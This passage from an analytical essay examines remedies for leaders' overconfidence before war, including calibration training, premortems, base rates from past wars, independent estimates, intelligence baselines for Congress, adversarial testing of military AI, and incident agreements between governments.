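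AI might have affected Trump's confidence indirectly, through the raid in Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had also used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. If Claude helped the raid go smoothly, and the raid made Trump more confident about Iran, then AI contributed to his confidence without advising him. How much Claude contributed to the raid is not public. To determine whether AI made Trump more confident, investigators would need the simulations that staff ran before 26 February, the results that reached him, and a record of what he expected before he saw them.

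## Ways to correct overconfidence before a war

The main remedies for overconfidence address different problems. Disclosure can end a disagreement caused by secret information, but bias remains until people change how they interpret the evidence they already have.

| Problem | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| People are too certain | Calibration training | A tendency to favour their own side |
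| People look mainly for evidence that supports their plan | Listing counterarguments and unknowns, or imagining that the plan has failed | The other side's secrets |
| The staff picks a plan whose chances it overestimated | Discounting the estimate towards the record of similar wars | Mistakes about which wars are similar |
| Advisers follow one another | Separate estimates before discussion | A bias that all the advisers share |
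| A weapon has never faced a capable enemy | Tests by outsiders who try to defeat it | Countermeasures that no tester thought of |
| Each government has secrets | Disclosure, shared tests and notices | Each government's bias |

### Practice at judging one's own certainty

When American weather forecasters predict an 80 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 80 per cent of the time. In one study, doctors who were 80 per cent sure that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 20 per cent of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a British guide to decision-making, attributes the difference to feedback. Forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, but doctors may wait much longer. Leaders get even less feedback than doctors, because few of them start more than one or two wars.

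Officials could practise forecasting on smaller questions, such as whether an ally will open its bases by the end of the month. In up to an hour of training, some of the Good Judgment Project's volunteer forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several judgments, use simple models and watch for common biases. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, the training halved their overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year. But the project's forecasters were only about 3 percentage points overconfident on average, far less than the officials Friedman surveyed.

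Shorter training has had mixed results. The two-minute warning in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* made officials less overconfident. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found a modest improvement among 153 students who trained for less than half an hour in total over 11 weeks. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no benefit from giving people scores for their probability judgments in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. This may be because a score shows people that they did badly but not what to change.

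Calibration training can also make people too cautious. In Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, overconfident analysts improved on estimation tasks, but underconfident analysts became more underconfident on some tasks. An agency should therefore measure its analysts' calibration before telling them all to be less certain.

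### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People often become too sure of an answer because they look for reasons to justify it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* by asking people to list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before stating their confidence. Considering the other answer helps partly because some people realise it is better and switch. In the experiments, listing reasons raised the share of correct answers from 62.9 to 69.7 per cent.

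A planner may also be overconfident because he has not thought about what he doesn't know. One way to correct this is to have people list the missing information before they state their confidence. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) explains this method with an example from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors. He might have been hiding weapons, or he might have wanted his enemies to think he had them. Noticing that the reason is unknown doesn't support either explanation, but it should make an observer less certain of both.

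INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which 254 people answered eight general knowledge questions. Those who received no help were overconfident by 24 percentage points. Considering an alternative answer reduced this to 18 points and listing unknowns reduced it to 16, so most of the overconfidence remained. In another experiment, listing unknowns lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident, so it may be safer than a general warning about overconfidence when some analysts are already too cautious.

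A staff officer could apply both methods to a war plan by writing down why the enemy's army could hold, then listing what nobody knows about the enemy's reserves, its allies and how it would respond to its leader's death. The experiments on these methods used trivia questions, and the participants had no plan to defend. The nearest test in a dispute comes from mock lawsuits, where listing the weaknesses of their own case helped students settle, though a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers.

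### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a leader tells the planning team to imagine that their plan has gone ahead and failed spectacularly. Each person writes down possible reasons for the failure. The team then shares the reasons and tries to fix the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, which lets people raise problems they might otherwise keep to themselves out of politeness or fear.

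Collins writes in *The premortem* that there is little research on premortems and that a common claim about them misstates the evidence. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The original experiment found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but it did not assess whether those reasons were good.

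In one of two later, more useful experiments, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's disadvantages. The students then proposed solutions, and the premortem group's confidence rose more than any other group's. Some of that recovery may have been justified if the solutions were good, but a military staff could also regain confidence by fixing a few small problems without dealing with the largest one.

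In the other, described in the thesis *How to Catch a Black Swan*, 101 experienced managers and engineers considered a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks by either brainstorming or a premortem. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible. These teams were also better at finding the risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

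*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals, such as improving their health. Premortems, in which people imagine failure, reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people mostly blamed their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as bad luck. Those who did premortems did no more to improve their results than the other groups did.

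Whether a leader can control a possible cause of failure matters less for deciding whether to go to war than for improving the plan. If bad weather or an unreliable ally could ruin an invasion, the leader should lower his estimate of its chances even if he can do nothing about either. But if he only wants to know whether his staff did its job well, he may dismiss such causes as excuses.

The Pentagon has also used premortems. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) report that an outside team led by Miller reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007 and learned something new from every premortem. This is the organisers' own account, and there was no comparison group. Miller and Rosenblum also warn that opponents of a strategy could use the results against it, or leak them to the press or Congress, so they held premortems quietly, in trusted groups,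 and kept no written record.

### Starting from similar wars

A military staff can start with the success rate in similar wars, then adjust for what is different this time. If it studies only its own plan, it can easily overlook how often such plans fail. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth tournament, trained forecasters who reported comparing an event with similar past cases were more accurate. They chose when to make these comparisons, so the comparisons may not have caused all of the difference.

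The same starting point can help correct the strategist's curse. Suppose the best-looking of several plans appears to have an 80 per cent chance of military success. By Lebow's estimate, states that started wars since 1648 succeeded militarily about half the time, so the staff takes 50 per cent as its starting point. It believes that the true chances of comparable plans vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that its own estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 15. It should then keep this share of the difference between its estimate and the starting point:

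10² ÷ (10² + 15²) = 100 ÷ 325 = 0.31

The corrected estimate is 50 + 0.31 × (80 − 50), or about 59 per cent. If each side expects war to bring it losses worth 10 per cent of what is in dispute, A would now accept a 49 per cent share instead of insisting on 70. An opponent that put A's chance of winning at 55 per cent would concede up to 65 per cent, so the correction makes a settlement possible.

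The answer depends heavily on which past cases the staff chooses. If the leader wants a political result, Lebow's figure is about a quarter, and the same calculation gives 42 per cent. But the record of past wars may be too pessimistic for a very strong state, because its weakest opponents often give in without fighting. A leader who wants a war can also pick a favourable comparison, such as a recent raid that went well. The staff should therefore choose the comparison before it knows what the answer will be, and show how other reasonable choices would change the result.

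### Critics and separate estimates

A leader can appoint someone to argue against a plan. This guarantees that the leader hears objections, but he may discount them because he knows the critic was told to object. George Ball, an American under secretary of state, argued against escalation in Vietnam, and colleagues came to treat him as the government's devil's advocate. President Johnson heard his case and escalated anyway. If a critic would oppose any plan, his opposition is weak evidence that a particular plan is bad. He is more useful if he identifies a specific assumption that others can check.

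Another safeguard is to collect advisers' estimates separately. Before hearing what the others or the leader think, each adviser writes down the chance of success, the likely length of the war and the main reason it might fail. If five advisers make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in estimating the chance of success, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only about 7 points. But if all five also overestimate that chance by 10 points because they overrate their own army, the average will still be about 10 points too high. The leader therefore needs estimates from people who did not write the plan and don't share its assumptions.

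It is best to collect these estimates early. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) found that people distort information while they are still making a decision, which makes them overconfident. An adviser who already leans towards war may read the next intelligence report as better news than it is. A premortem usually begins after the team has finished its plan, which may therefore be too late. A leader could hold one on the choice to fight before asking for detailed plans.

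### A record of what leaders assumed

Writing down the assumptions behind a war makes it harder to change them unnoticed afterwards. The War Powers Resolution requires an American president to notify Congress when he sends forces into hostilities. Classified briefings often follow, but Just Security points out that no rule reliably gives Congress a record of what the intelligence agencies believed before the fighting began.

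Just Security proposes an intelligence baseline that would record the agencies' judgments, their confidence in each, gaps in their information, any dissents, and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success. The congressional intelligence committees could then compare later claims of victory with updated assessments. The proposal would also protect analysts who complain of manipulation and create a review board independent of the director of national intelligence.

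The baseline would be more useful if it included probabilities and dates. A forecast that "the enemy will probably give in quickly" is hard to prove wrong. If officials instead forecast a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will accept their terms within six weeks, Congress can ask after six weeks why the war is continuing. One failed forecast would not show that the estimate was bad, but a record of forecasts and outcomes from many operations would show whether officials were too certain.

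Such a record might make a president more careful because he would know that others could later compare his assumptions with the results. It could also make advisers vaguer, or lead them to move frank discussions out of official meetings, which is why Miller and Rosenblum avoid written records. A government could try to encourage both caution and frankness by leaving a premortem unrecorded and then requiring a written statement of the assumptions that survived it, though nobody has yet tested whether this would work.

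### Testing AI against people who want it to fail

People who gain nothing from an AI system's success should test it, and they should be free to try to defeat it. In the earlier example, only 19 of the software's 119 alarms were for real missile launchers. If an independent team added 200 decoys and the software flagged half of them, only 19 of its 219 alarms would be right, or about 9 per cent. An exercise like this would let planners discover the weakness before a war starts.

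*AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by the Washington research institute CNAS, warns that governments may cut this kind of testing short because they fear that rivals will deploy first. It compares this with the hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Even a thorough test covers only the countermeasures the testers can imagine, so passing one should not make a commander certain that the system will work.

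Software could report its error rate with its advice. For an officer looking at an alarm, "about one alarm in eleven is right under these conditions" is more useful than "the system detects 95 per cent of launchers". A forecasting model could show how often its past predictions at the same probability came true, and how few of them concerned wars between major powers.

Users must also pay attention to such warnings, and the West Point cadets paid more attention to them than the public did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends training for everyone from watch officers to senior policymakers, and cites research in which people who knew little about AI were more likely to trust it too much. But in the law school test experiment, people who knew more about AI were no better at judging their own work, so training should also include practice in catching a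 system's mistakes.

### Shared tests and notices between governments

Governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. CNAS compares this to how the United States promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons but does not release its reviews of particular weapons. Governments could also agree on common testing standards. If they also shared some results, each would have less freedom to choose the measure that made its own side look best.

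Another proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would notify one another when they deployed such systems in disputed areas, follow rules for encounters and keep a hotline for emergencies. They could check compliance by observing how each other's drones behave, since they cannot inspect the drones' code.

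This would mainly reduce the danger that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. It would do little to change the mind of a leader who expects to win easily. It might not even prevent incidents, since American and Chinese ships and aircraft kept having dangerous encounters after the two countries signed agreements in 1998 and 2014. Still, a notice could correct a mistaken belief in a crisis, such as that a rival had deliberately ordered a drone to approach.

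Helping a rival test its weapons also has a drawback, because the weapons may become more reliable. CNAS says governments would have to weigh this against the danger of facing unsafe weapons. Testing could also reduce the rival's overconfidence, because a rival that tests its systems honestly is more likely to learn what they cannot do.

### Why governments hide their strengths

Revealing a weapon can correct a rival's overconfidence, but it also helps the rival prepare. Suppose A's chance of winning is 50 per cent without a new cyber weapon, 75 per cent if it uses the weapon by surprise, and 60 per cent if B knows about the weapon and prepares. Each side expects costs of 10.

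If A hides the weapon, it will insist on at least 65 per cent of what is in dispute. B thinks the two sides are evenly matched and will concede no more than 60, so they fight. If A shows the weapon, both put A's chance of winning at 60 per cent and would accept a settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent. But if A expects to get the middle of that range, 60 per cent, it does better to keep the secret and fight for an expected 65, so the two sides can miss the chance of peace even if both are perfectly rational.

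But A has a reason to reveal a weapon that is hard to counter. If A would still have a 73 per cent chance of winning after showing it, the two sides could settle between 63 and 83, and the middle of that range is worth more to A than a surprise attack. Governments should therefore be more willing to reveal large forces and durable advantages than a software flaw that an enemy could repair in a day.

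Rivals also have to decide whether to believe what they see. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again, which made the fleet look larger. This contributed to American fears of a "bomber gap". AI may be even easier to exaggerate, because observers cannot count software as they count aircraft. CNAS expects relative strength to become harder to judge as military power shifts into software, though it adds that AI could also improve intelligence enough to make it easier.

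Even a convincing demonstration of a weapon may not correct overconfidence that comes from bias. If B already knew about A's weapon but thought A's soldiers were too timid to use it well, seeing the weapon gives B little reason to change its mind. A might do better to let a third country that B trusts assess both armies, although B could dismiss that assessment too.

### When correction fails or does harm

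Accurate intelligence estimates can correct a leader's overconfidence only if the leader heeds them. Mandel and Barnes's study shows that an intelligence office's forecasts can be well calibrated, but political leaders decide whether to fight. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, American reforms concentrated on analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* notes that a 2004 law required analysts to use structured techniques intended to reduce bias. Such techniques could not have made President Trump heed the warnings he received about Iran. Just Security concedes that its proposals would not stop a president determined to act.

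The benefits of training may also disappear before a crisis. In the Good Judgment Project they lasted into a second year, but an official may take a course ten years before he advises on a war. If the Rubicon theory is right, confidence also rises once leaders feel committed to fighting. Short exercises repeated during a crisis might therefore help more than one course early in a career, though this too needs testing.

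Correcting only one government's overconfidence may not be enough to prevent a war. In the dispute over the province, A's true chance of winning is 60 per cent. Suppose each side overrates its own chance by 15 points. If A corrects its error, it will accept 50 per cent of the province and B will concede up to 55 per cent, so they can settle. But if each side overrates its chance by 25 points, B will concede only 45 per cent, so they cannot settle even if A corrects its error.

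Correcting pessimism can even cause a war. When A overrated itself by 25 points and B underrated itself by 10, they could settle on a division that gave A between 75 and 80. If a better intelligence service corrected only B's estimate, B would concede no more than 70 while A still demanded at least 75, so no division would satisfy both. B would be right to resist A's inflated demand, but its more accurate estimate would not make peace more likely unless A also lowered its own.

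Underconfidence is also harmful. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 10 by fighting, so that war is worth 50 to it. If A believes its chance is only 40 per cent, it will accept as little as 30 to avoid war. A rival that notices this can demand more, and may doubt that A would fight. Deterrence depends on the rival expecting resistance, so a government that underestimates itself can invite an attack. British and French fears of German bombing helped Hitler gain the Sudetenland without a war, and he soon demanded more.

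*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that faster analysis by AI might give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, but only if they trust it enough to use it. Some distrust can also be valuable. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Always doubting such systems would have worked that night, but it would also mean dismissing a warning of a real attack.
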